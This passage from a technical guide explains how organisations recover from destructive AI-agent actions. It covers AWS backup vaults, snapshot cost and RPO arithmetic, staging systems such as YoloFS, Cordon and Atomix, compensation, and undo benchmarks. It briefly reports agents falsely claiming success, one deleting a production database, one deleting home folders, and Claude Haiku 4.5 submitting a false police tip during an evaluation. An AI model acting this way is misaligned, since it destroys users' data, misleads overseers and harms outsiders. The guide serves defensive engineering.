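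UniSuper had fully restored its services by 15 May, 13 days after the deletion. The teams had to recover hundreds of virtual machines and restore network and security settings before everything worked again. A company that backs up only its data should expect a similar delay.

### Locked vaults and copies in a second account

AWS Backup keeps backups in containers called vaults, which customers can lock in governance or compliance mode, much as in S3 Object Lock. Customers can change or remove a compliance lock during a grace period of at least 72 hours. After that, the lock stays for as long as the vault contains backups.

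A compliance lock still has several gaps:

- If the company closes its account, AWS keeps the backups for 90 days and then deletes them, locked or not.
- The lock preserves old backups but doesn't make new ones. If an agent turns off the backup schedule and the company keeps backups for 30 days, the last good copy expires 30 days later.
- A vault can have a minimum retention period. If an agent shortens the retention in the backup plan to less than this, new backups fail.
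- An agent with `ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute` can share a locked disk snapshot with an outside account. The data is safe from deletion but not from disclosure.
- An agent with `ec2:DisableImage` can disable a machine image, which blocks restores from it until someone enables it again.

The company should deny the agent both permissions, but the role that runs the backups needs the first one to copy snapshots between accounts.

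The order company could also copy its backups to a second account. AWS requires both accounts to belong to the same organisation, its term for a group of accounts under one management account. The destination vault lets the production account copy backups in but rejects its other requests, so an agent in that account can't delete the copies. AWS Backup re-encrypts each copy with the destination vault's key, so destroying the production key doesn't make the copies unreadable.

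This protection makes recovery slower. AWS Backup can't restore directly from one account into another, so the company must first copy the backup back to the original account, which can take several hours for a large database. That could use up the order company's four-hour RTO before the restore begins.

AWS also sells a stricter vault that is always in compliance mode and stores its backups in an account that AWS owns. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* explains that another account can restore directly from this vault if the owner has shared it. If someone closes the owner's account, a group of approvers the company named in advance can still recover the backups until the post-closure period ends. The vault doesn't accept every type of resource, so customers should check AWS's list before relying on it.

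### How much recent work each copy loses

Copies that are harder for an agent to reach are often less up to date. The most current copies usually support point-in-time recovery, which restores a database by loading a full backup and then replaying the transaction log, a record of every change, up to a chosen moment. AWS Backup can restore to any second as far back as 35 days, according to AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)*.

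According to AWS, RDS uploads the log every five minutes, so a sudden loss should erase at most about five minutes of work. The order company would lose less than one order on average, compared with the 210 it lost by relying on its nightly backup. Point-in-time recovery works even better against a bad write, because the database is still running and can upload the rest of its log. The company can then restore to the second before the agent's command, if it has logged when the command ran.

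These benefits don't carry over to a second account. AWS's *Copying continuous backups* explains that AWS Backup takes a snapshot and copies that instead of the continuous backup, on the schedule in the backup plan. AWS also warns that copying snapshots to another region lengthens the RPO, which depends on how often the customer makes and copies them.

The time a copy takes also counts. If a company takes a snapshot every I hours and each copy takes C hours to arrive, the worst loss is

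I + C

Suppose the order company takes its daily snapshot at 02:00 and the copy arrives at 05:00. If a disaster happens at 04:59, the newest complete copy is from 02:00 the day before, almost 27 hours earlier. The company would miss its 24-hour RPO even though every backup had run on time.

| Copy | Most recent work it can lose |
|---|---|
| Final snapshot taken during deletion | None that the database had saved |
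| Point-in-time recovery, including retained automated backups | About 5 minutes |
| Hourly snapshot in a locked vault in the same account | About 1 hour |
| Hourly snapshot that takes 20 minutes to copy to a second account | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Nightly snapshot that takes 3 hours to copy to a second account | About 27 hours |

The last three rows assume the schedules invented for the order company. The hourly copy in a second account would still exceed the company's illustrative budget of one lost hour per quarter. The company could keep point-in-time recovery for ordinary mistakes and have the shop write each new order to a file in the second account. If the production account were lost, staff could load the missing orders from those files.

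### Capturing state before a change

Scheduled backups happen at fixed times, whatever the agent is doing. Before a risky change, the company can take a copy specifically for that change. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, anyone who wants to treat an action as restorable on the strength of such a capture must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. For a change to the order database, the procedure would be:

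1. The harness requests a manual snapshot.
2. It waits until AWS lists the snapshot as available, since a request that AWS has accepted may still fail.
3. It records the snapshot's identifier next to the proposed change, in a log that the agent cannot edit.
4. It lets the agent make the change.

If any of the first three steps fails, the harness withholds the change and tells a person. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files, and their set-up withheld the edit in all 12 trials where they made the capture unavailable. The harness should check these steps because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

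The snapshot shows the database as it was when the capture started. If the capture started at 14:00 and the change runs at 14:12, the snapshot is missing any orders placed in those 12 minutes. Point-in-time recovery can restore those orders.

RDS allows only 100 manual snapshots per region, so an agent that takes one before each of ten risky changes a day would reach the limit in ten days. The next snapshot would fail, and the harness would rightly stop the agent. Someone in a hurry might then let the agent delete old snapshots, which would undo the separation of credentials. A scheduled program with its own credentials should delete them instead.

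A capture covers only the state that someone thought to save. Suppose the agent mistakenly marks 300 orders as shipped, which triggers an email to each customer and a message to the warehouse. Restoring the database corrects the orders but can't recall the emails. It may even make matters worse, because customers will get a second email when their parcels actually ship. Waghmare and Sufi note that a capture of one private file can't justify treating payments, access changes, triggered automation or disclosure as restorable.

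Capturing state before a change may not reduce approval requests much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how often a policy would have required approval. The runs included 59 additions to files, of which 15 met their conditions for a private capture. Restoring the saved copy worked in all 15 cases, although the storage was simulated. But 14 of the 15 were in runs where the benchmark had planted an attack in the agent's input. Across the 1,209 ordinary runs, capture reduced approval requests from 1,904 to 1,903. The benchmarks contain few of the file and database changes that infrastructure agents make, so the reduction could be larger for those agents. For now, the better reason to capture state is to let the company recover from a change it has approved.

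### What the copies cost

The first snapshot of an RDS database contains everything, and each later one adds only the data that has changed since the last. For daily snapshots, the storage needed is therefore roughly

full copy + (daily change × days retained)

A 2-terabyte database that changes by 2% a day adds 0.04 terabytes of snapshot data daily. If the company keeps its snapshots for 30 days, it needs 2 + 0.04 × 30 = 3.2 terabytes of storage.

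*RDS Backup Cost*, a pricing guide from the vendor Usage.ai, gives a rate of $0.095 per gigabyte per month for automated backups kept after their database is deleted. At that rate, storing 3.2 terabytes costs $304 a month. Prices vary by region, so a company should check AWS's price list before budgeting.

The bill is lower while the database is running, because AWS doesn't charge for backup storage up to the total size of the customer's running databases in the region. With one 2-terabyte database running, the company would pay for the other 1.2 terabytes, or $114 a month at the same rate. If an agent deleted that database and the company kept the backups, the charge would rise to $304, unless other databases were running.

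A backup in a second account starts with another full copy. If that account runs no databases and the rate is the same, the backup adds $304 a month, for a total of $418. Keeping the second backup for only seven days would reduce it to 2.28 terabytes, or about $217 a month. Shortening the retention period saves fairly little because most of the cost is for the full copy.

The formula can greatly underestimate the storage needed for more frequent snapshots. If the same 2% of the data changes every hour, each hourly snapshot stores it again, and 30 days of changes could take up to 0.04 × 24 × 30 = 28.8 terabytes instead of 1.2. Keeping hourly snapshots for two days and daily ones for 30 would avoid most of the extra storage. An agent that rewrites the whole database in one night could also add up to 2 terabytes to the next snapshot. An alert on unusually large snapshots would help control costs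 and might also reveal a mass overwrite while good copies still exist.

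## Staging changes before they take effect, and compensating for those that have

Backups help after an agent has destroyed something. An organisation can also use staging, where the agent works on a separate copy and its changes become permanent only when a person or a trusted program commits them. Terraform's plan command already previews changes, but staging also lets the agent keep working as if they had happened. When a change can't wait, the organisation has to rely on compensation, a further action that offsets its effects.

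### A file system that waits for the user

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, stages an agent's changes to files. It covers the computer's whole file system, and every command the agent runs goes through it, so it stages a deletion whether the agent uses the usual command or a Python script.

When the agent opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit or discard anything itself.

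YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and it can go forward again because YoloFS keeps the abandoned states. Git offers similar comparisons, but it tracks only selected files, and an agent can delete the Git history, as the Reddit developer found.

Staging can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS controls reading through permissions. If a command tries to read a private key and no rule covers it, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. The user can save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

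Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a build or a code check, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for any. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. One of these three involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original.

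The user could still reject those three changes before committing them, but someone who approves without reading would lose the files. The test projects also had at most 41 lines of code each, which made unexpected changes easier to spot. Agents would probably catch fewer of them in a large project.

On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, so staging isn't the only way to reduce prompts.

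For infrastructure, the main limitation of YoloFS is that it stages changes to files but not requests to a cloud provider. If Grigorev had used it, it could have listed the replaced state file as a change, which might have warned him. But `terraform destroy` would still have deleted the database at AWS immediately, and discarding the session afterwards would have restored only his local files.

### Holding requests to outside services

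*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stages an agent's outgoing requests as well as its file changes. The system intercepts each tool call before it runs, puts file changes in a private copy, and holds messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox. It checks the whole task before committing the files and sending the requests. If the check fails, it discards both.

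Checking a whole task can reveal a problem that checking each call separately would miss. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the secret even if the agent has reworded the text.

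The researchers built 45 risky workflows, including changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. However, the researchers designed the workflows around the risks Cordon checks for, so the results do not show how well it would handle unfamiliar risks.

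The added time depends mostly on the approver. The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds when someone approved every risky transaction, an increase of 5.80 seconds (22.7%). Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time than without Cordon, partly because Cordon cut some risky runs short. These figures imply a wait of only 12 or 13 seconds per approval, and an engineer in a meeting will take much longer.

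Some calls can't wait in an outbox. If an agent asks for a new server, it needs the server's address for the next step. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore treat effects differently according to whether anyone can reverse them:

- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable reservation, happen at once. If the task fails, Atomix runs a compensating action.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as changes to local files, wait until the task commits. If it fails, Atomix discards them.
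- **Irreversible effects**, such as emails, also wait. The agent receives a reply that the request is queued.

The Atomix paper gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately, but Atomix holds back the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee.

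Atomix also has to make sure that one agent doesn't act on something another agent is still changing. It gives each piece of work a position in a queue. A transaction T, meaning a group of actions that must succeed or fail together, can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

Here e(T) is the transaction's position, and frontier(r) is the position up to which all work on resource r has finished. Suppose one agent's transaction at position 5 changes the address on an order, while another agent's transaction at position 7 cancels the order and emails the customer. The order's frontier can't pass 5 until the address change finishes, so the email waits. If the change makes the second agent's information out of date, Atomix aborts the cancellation.

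Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 emails that the system should not have sent, because the task had failed or a later check had rejected it.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the event | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods also delivered 500 legitimate emails. Two other methods that held emails back also sent none of the wrong ones, but needed more code for each tool. The last row matters for anyone who relies on published labels, because holding irreversible actions works only if the organisation has classified them correctly.

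Even with correct labels, Atomix can't guarantee that two outside actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a task ends with an email and a bank transfer, the email may be sent and the transfer may fail. Atomix can record what happened, but the guarantee would require support from the services themselves.

### A server migration that fails at step three

Many infrastructure tasks need their early steps to take effect before the later ones can begin. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes handling a long database task as a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions with other work allowed in between. If they don't all finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that did. Other users can see and act on each step before the saga finishes.

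Suppose the order company's agent moves the shop's website to a new server. The first two steps succeed, but after the third, some customers can't check out. The agent notices after 30 minutes. The shop normally gets ten orders an hour, so it would have received five in that time, but two of them failed.

| Step | Reverse action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a new server | Delete it | A $2 charge |
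| 2. Give the server a login to the order database | Delete the login | A test order that the server added |
| 3. Send customers to the new server | Send them back to the old server | Two failed orders worth $100, and any shopping baskets stored on the new server |
| 4. Delete the old server | None, unless the company has a copy | Nothing, because the agent has not reached this step |

The agent reverses step three, then two, then one. If it deleted the new server first, customers would still be sent there and the whole shop would be down. In a database, a failed transaction normally leaves no changes, so compensation would begin with step two. A failed infrastructure step may have partly worked, as step three did here, so it needs its own reverse action.

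By the end, customers are using the old server again, but the company has lost up to $102 and someone has to find and remove the test order. The two customers may also have bought elsewhere. The result would have been much worse if the agent had deleted the old server at step two. A step that can't be undone belongs at the end of the plan, preferably a few days after the new server starts handling normal traffic.

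An organisation can build these reverse actions into the agent's tools. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) lets agents choose from only seven repair actions, including restarting a service, moving traffic away from it and changing the number of servers. Each action has a declared way to retry, reverse or compensate for it, such as removing three servers after adding three. A separate program checks and runs the actions, and by default blocks irreversible ones such as deleting a database table.

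In Bindschaedler's simulations, this reduced the rate of harm from agents' actions from 77% to 4%. In experiments on running test applications, the rate was 90% for unrestricted agents and zero for restricted ones. Much of the benefit may come from removing dangerous options, because an agent can't delete a table if it has no tool for doing so. The reverse actions can also fail, in which case the program alerts a person instead of trying to compensate for the failure.

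### Rewinding the whole system

Reversing steps one at a time is difficult once a mistake has spread through a system and users have kept working. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, developed a method for this situation and built it into an email server. The server logs each user action before the request reaches the mail system. After a mistake, the administrator rewinds all stored data to an earlier time, repairs the fault and replays the logged actions.

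Suppose an administrator installs a faulty spam filter at 09:00 and discovers at noon that it has been deleting genuine mail. The administrator rewinds the server to 09:00, removes the filter and replays three hours of deliveries and user actions. The missing messages now arrive, and users keep the changes they made that morning.

The replay can produce a different result from what users first saw. For example, someone may have replied to a message that the repaired server now treats as spam. Brown and Patterson track such inconsistencies and compensate for them. They report that logging slowed the server only slightly and that one disk could hold days or weeks of records. But they acknowledge in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that it is hard to tell which changes a system can recover and which it can't.

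If the order company used this method, its log would have to separate customers' requests from the agent's. Otherwise, the replay could repeat the mistake the company was trying to undo. The agent should also have no permission to edit the log.

### Cloud repairs with an undo stack

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that repair cloud systems without waiting for a person. It uses separate agents to detect failures, diagnose them, make repairs and undo repairs that don't work. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

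Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the system's state before the repair and gives it a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity. After the last command, STRATUS keeps the repair only if the system is still running and

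μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

In one of the researchers' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before reducing it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs faulty software and the severity rises from 15 to 30. STRATUS then undoes the installation, and the severity returns to 15.

So that changes can be undone, STRATUS keeps a stack of the agent's changes and the earlier state of each affected resource. The undo agent works back from the most recent change. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

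The researchers prove that severity, measured between repairs, never exceeds its starting level, since any repair that raises it is undone. They assume that only one agent can change the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They also assume a limit on the number of commands, which keeps a failed repair from running indefinitely.

Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. If customers place orders during a repair, restoring everything to its earlier state would erase them. The stack avoids this by restoring only the resources that the agent changed, but the system may then differ from its earlier state in ways that matter to the repair. The researchers acknowledge that application data and interactions with outside services may need more complicated compensation.

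The guarantee also allows the system to get much worse during a repair. In the faulty software example, customers would be using the system at severity 30 before the undo began. The score doesn't measure data loss either, so a repair that deleted an old backup might raise no alerts and could pass the test. STRATUS relies on separate rules against destructive commands to prevent this, but the researchers say those rules may not catch everything.

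On two sets of cloud repair tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents. The researchers attribute much of this to undo, which reverses a failed repair so that its changes don't interfere with the next attempt. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, all much older than the models available at the end of 2026.

### Looking for a way back before approval

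STRATUS measures the effect of a repair after making it, while POLAR, the scoring system from Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to reverse an action before allowing it. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current state and works backwards through the proposed calls, searching human-written rules for a reverse of each. If it can't find a way to reverse a call, it blocks the change and identifies that call.

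For a reverse action that leaves some loss behind, the score is

φ = w × (1 − loss)

Here w is the author's confidence in the written rule. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81, just above POLAR's threshold of 0.8. A loss of 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.72, and POLAR would refuse. In the server migration, POLAR could find a way to reverse each of the first three steps but not the deletion of the old server. The company could then approve the first three steps and postpone the deletion.

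POLAR doesn't run the reverse actions or simulate the system after the change. A refund may therefore look possible when POLAR approves a payment but fail when someone needs it. Kang and colleagues call the sequence of reverse actions a hypothesis about recovery, not proof of it.

The experiments also leave the value of POLAR's search in doubt. On airline tasks with one small model, the full system raised the average score by 0.080. A version that recognised only exact reverses raised it by 0.087, even though the airline tools had none, so it refused almost every change. In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. For now, the search looks more useful for showing a reviewer which step cannot be undone than for deciding whether to allow it.

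### Messages, payments and a false police tip

Staging no longer helps once the effects of an action reach someone outside the organization, and compensation then depends partly on what that person does. A company can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Similarly, the recipient of a mistaken email may act on it before the correction arrives, and disclosing a secret can't be undone.

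Backups can do little in cases like one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Restoring Anthropic's own systems could not have withdrawn the tip. Someone could have told the police that it was false, but that would have helped most before an investigator spent time on it. Staging could have stopped the submission if the harness had recognised it as a message to an outsider. That is difficult with a general browser tool, because pressing a button on a test page and submitting a police form can look like the same kind of action. Anthropic took the simpler step of suspending live internet access for all its internal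 evaluations.

An agent that has to contact outsiders can't work under such a ban, but delaying its messages may still help. Suppose the order company had held all shipping emails for 15 minutes when its agent wrongly marked 300 orders as shipped. If a warehouse worker noticed the mistake after five minutes, the company could discard the emails along with the mistaken changes. If nobody noticed for an hour, the emails would already have gone out, and the company would have to write to the 300 customers again.

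### When restoring an agent repeats its mistake

Some harnesses save checkpoints of the agent, including its conversation and its progress through a task. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but does not undo its changes to external systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) therefore distinguishes the state of the agent, the program coordinating it, and external systems. External changes are reversible only if they were staged, and otherwise need compensation.

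Restoring a checkpoint can even make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of what it did. Suppose the order company's agent asks a payment company to refund a customer $50. The payment company sends the money, but its reply gets lost. The harness restores the agent to its state before the request, the agent asks again, and the customer receives $100. Repeated requests also explain the 200 wrongly sent emails in the checkpoint row of Atomix's results.

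*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of failure by running the same task with and without a fault. Across 12 workflows, agents passed 83.5% of the runs without a fault, but recovered in only 46.7% of the fault runs paired with those successes. An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will recover.

Checking whether a request went through before sending it again can prevent some of these repeats. In a small experiment on two UndoBench workflows, a program that first checked with the outside system avoided a repeat in all 40 simulated cases. Because the researchers scripted the check, this doesn't show that an agent would remember to make it, so the harness should make it instead.

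Another protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The harness has to store the key outside the agent's checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint could erase it. If a service doesn't support these keys or provide a way to check the earlier request, a person should find out what happened before the agent retries.

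## Restoring data without losing later work, and testing that restores succeed

When no further action can offset an agent's mistake, the organisation has to restore data from a copy made before the mistake. Customers and staff have usually kept working since then, so the restore has to bring back what the agent destroyed without erasing what they have added.

### A restore from start to finish

Suppose the order company's agent tries to correct one customer's address at 14:00 and gives every customer the same address. A warehouse worker notices at 16:00 that all the parcels have the same address on their labels. By then the company has taken 20 more orders, and three customers have corrected their own addresses.

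The first step is to stop the agent, which may be about to attempt a repair. Closing the harness may not be enough, because jobs the agent started at the cloud provider can keep running. An administrator should cancel any of these jobs that write to the database.

The administrator then revokes the agent's credential so that no other session can use it. If the website used the same credential, this would take the shop offline, which is a good reason to give the agent its own. An agent with enough permission can create new credentials, so the administrator should look for those too.

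Before changing anything else, staff copy the agent's conversation, the harness's record of tool calls and the provider's event log to storage that the agent can't reach. They also take a snapshot of the damaged database, because no other copy contains the 20 new orders. If a retention window might close during the repair, they extend it.

The logs help staff choose the recovery point, the moment whose data they will restore. It should be just before the agent's first harmful command, which may be earlier than the one somebody noticed. Suppose the log shows that the agent also deleted 12 discount codes at 13:20. A copy from 13:59 has the right addresses but not the codes. A copy from 13:19 has the codes but lacks any address changes customers made in the next 40 minutes. With point-in-time recovery, the company can restore both copies, then take the codes from the earlier one and the addresses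 from the later one.

Staff restore these copies as new databases beside the live one, so a failed restore does no further damage. The new databases must not be able to send anything outside, because they may contain the same scheduled emails and webhooks (automatic messages to other systems) as the original and could send them again. Having several similar databases also makes it easier to delete the wrong one. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, mentions taking care not to confuse his restored database with the empty one he had created while waiting for AWS.

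The next step is reconciliation, which means combining the restored data with legitimate later changes. Here only the addresses and codes are wrong, so staff keep the live database and copy the correct values into it from the restored data. They replace an address only if it is still the wrong one, which preserves the three customers' corrections.

If the agent had damaged most of the database, it would be easier to put the restored copy into service and add the 20 orders to it. But the company could then reuse order numbers. If the last order in the restored copy were number 5,000, the next customer would get number 5,001, which already appears in someone else's confirmation email. To prevent such duplicates, GitLab, which hosts software projects, raised all its ID counters by 100,000 before reopening, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The order company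 should also compare its restored orders with the payment company's records, since a customer may have paid for an order that is missing.

Staff must briefly pause new orders while they copy the last changes to the restored database. They then connect the website to the restored database, check that it works and resume orders. The old database should stay available, but read-only, until they are confident that nothing is missing. No one should consider giving the agent access again before then.

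### Undoing one change and losing another

The simplest way to undo a change is to put back the saved state. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else has made a legitimate change in the meantime. They had an agent's edit changed back in four text files, using three methods:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Three-way merge |
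|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file restored | Original file restored | Original file restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later edit lost | No change, left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | No change, left for a person | No change, left for a person |

All four files gave the same result in each case, and restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials that had one. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing three versions of the file: the one before the agent's edit, the one just after it, and the current one. It uses the comparison to identify the agent's change and remove only that. When both edits affect the same line, the program can't determine which words to keep, so a person has to decide.

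Someone still needs to read the merged text, even when the merge succeeds. If the agent adds a discount to a price list and a colleague later writes "the discount above ends on Friday" in another paragraph, a merge that undoes the agent's edit will remove the discount but keep the colleague's sentence about it.

One documented way to undo a Git commit (a saved set of changes) is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked in ordinary cases, but Waghmare and Sufi found two exceptions. The first was a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work. The reset restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. The next commit would therefore contain the combined text but record only one of the two lines it came from, which can cause trouble when someone merges the same work again.

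The second exception occurred when a colleague had committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested SQLite, a program that keeps a database in a single file. In one scenario, the agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the user's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a restore test that only compared the two states would have passed despite the lost row.

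For changes to existing rows, a conditional update is safer. If the agent has mistakenly cut the price of product 17 from $50 to $5, the undo command would be:

`UPDATE products SET price = 50 WHERE id = 17 AND price = 5`

In the experiments, updates of this kind restored the old value and left other rows unchanged. If someone had changed the same row in the meantime, the command matched nothing and the later value survived. The command can still wrongly replace a $5 price if a manager has since decided that $5 is right, because it can't distinguish the manager's $5 from the agent's. Checking a version number that increases with every edit would solve this.

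These tests are small and artificial. The file experiment used four made-up files, and the Git and SQLite experiments covered two versions each of 16 scenarios. Every later edit began after the agent had finished, so the tests don't cover two users writing at once, which is normal in a busy database. They are good evidence that an undo can destroy later work, but they can't show how often it does.

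### What users report about recovery features

Some users have lost work by undoing an agent's edits. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, cites a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

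Hapuarachchi searched for public evidence on eight recovery mechanisms in 50 systems. Twelve were open-source programs for running agents over long periods, 26 were coding harnesses and 12 were research prototypes. The search found 128 reports of someone using a mechanism in real work, all from the first two groups. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. The outcome of the other ten was unclear.

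| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes together | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for effects on outside systems | 0 | 0 |

Logs were the only mechanism that appeared in the reports with no failures. They don't restore anything, but they let the operator work out what had happened and repair it, which is a reason to preserve them early in a restore. Human approval failed nine times. In one case, a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a package installation and then watched the agent delete files in their home folders.

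These reports do not show that rollback fails 14 times out of 15. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is on GitHub issue pages, where people go when something breaks. Hapuarachchi also recorded at most one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so the 15 rollback reports represent 15 systems, regardless of how often people used rollback. AI agents did the initial classification, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label.

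None of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offers a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two, Langflow and Letta, undo some of their own writes when a later step fails, but that wouldn't refund a customer. Compensation had been tested on benchmarks in three research prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using them in real work. An organisation that wants to be able to compensate for its agent's payments or bookings will probably have to build the reverse actions itself.

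Research on agents that keep information between tasks has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and describes rollback as the rarest capability. Far more of the work concerns storing and retrieving information than repairing it.

### How well agents recover from faults

*UndoBench* gives some reasons for caution about having the agent carry out the restore itself. The benchmark, which found recovery much less common than ordinary success, has 36 workflows in eight areas, including databases, cloud services, Git and payments. Its main results come from 12 workflows that the researchers held back for testing. The fault in the main study was that the outside service carried out the agent's request, but its reply never arrived.

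The researchers measured recovery only in runs where the agent had succeeded without the fault, so an agent's inability to do the task wasn't counted as a failure to recover. When the harness simply repeated the failed call, the agents recovered in 43% of these runs, and the outside service carried out an action twice in 53% of all trials.

The main study used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, but newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the tasks when no fault occurred, but with simple retries after a fault, they recovered in only 21% and 22% of cases. The retry method probably explains much of this, since even a capable model can't prevent a duplicate payment if the harness has already resent the request.

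The timing of the fault made a large difference. The researchers tested the two newer models on four workflows with several steps, and measured these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the outside system, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

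Retrying a request is safe if nothing has happened yet, but can make matters worse if the change is half finished. Checking first helped with only one of the four workflows, where the check showed that a new cloud service already existed, so the agent could go on to direct traffic to it. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file that nothing removed, so every later attempt failed.

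Only three of the 12 test workflows used a service that supported idempotency keys. When the researchers added support to all 12, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model gave an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

The 12 tasks used simulated services, and repeating each one 20 times doesn't broaden the selection. None involved restoring a deleted database. But the agents did worst on steps that can stop halfway, and a restore has many of these. A person should run the restore until the organisation has tested its agent on this specific task.

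A procedure written in advance is also safer than one an agent invents during an outage. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had a model change an agent's own settings and tools and write instructions for undoing each change. Out of 600 tasks, 197 produced a useful change whose undo failed when the researchers tried it from a range of starting states. A program with full information could repair only 48 of the 197 using the undo commands the model had been given, but 191 using a larger set. In most cases, then, the model lacked the commands it needed, so more attempts would not have helped.

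### GitLab's missing backups

At about 23:30 on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted the files of the company's main database. No AI agent was involved. The engineer had meant to clear the secondary server, which keeps a continuously updated copy, but was working on the main one. The command had already removed about 300 gigabytes by the time the engineer stopped it. GitLab had several sources from which it might have restored the database:

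| Copy | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| Secondary database server | Engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily export to Amazon S3 | The bucket was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots | GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test environment | Usable, and about six hours old |

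The exports had failed because the export program was for version 9.2 of the database software and GitLab was running 9.6. Each time, the program stopped with an error and the server emailed a warning, but the receiving mail system rejected the warnings because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so the failures went unnoticed. GitLab had left disk snapshots off partly because it assumed its other backups were sufficient.

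By luck, an engineer had made the six-hour-old snapshot that afternoon to get fresh data for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a day of work instead of about six hours.

Restoring even this copy was slow. It was on cheap disks that could transfer only about 60 megabits per second, so copying it took around 18 hours. The time to copy a database is roughly

hours = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ (megabits per second × 3,600)

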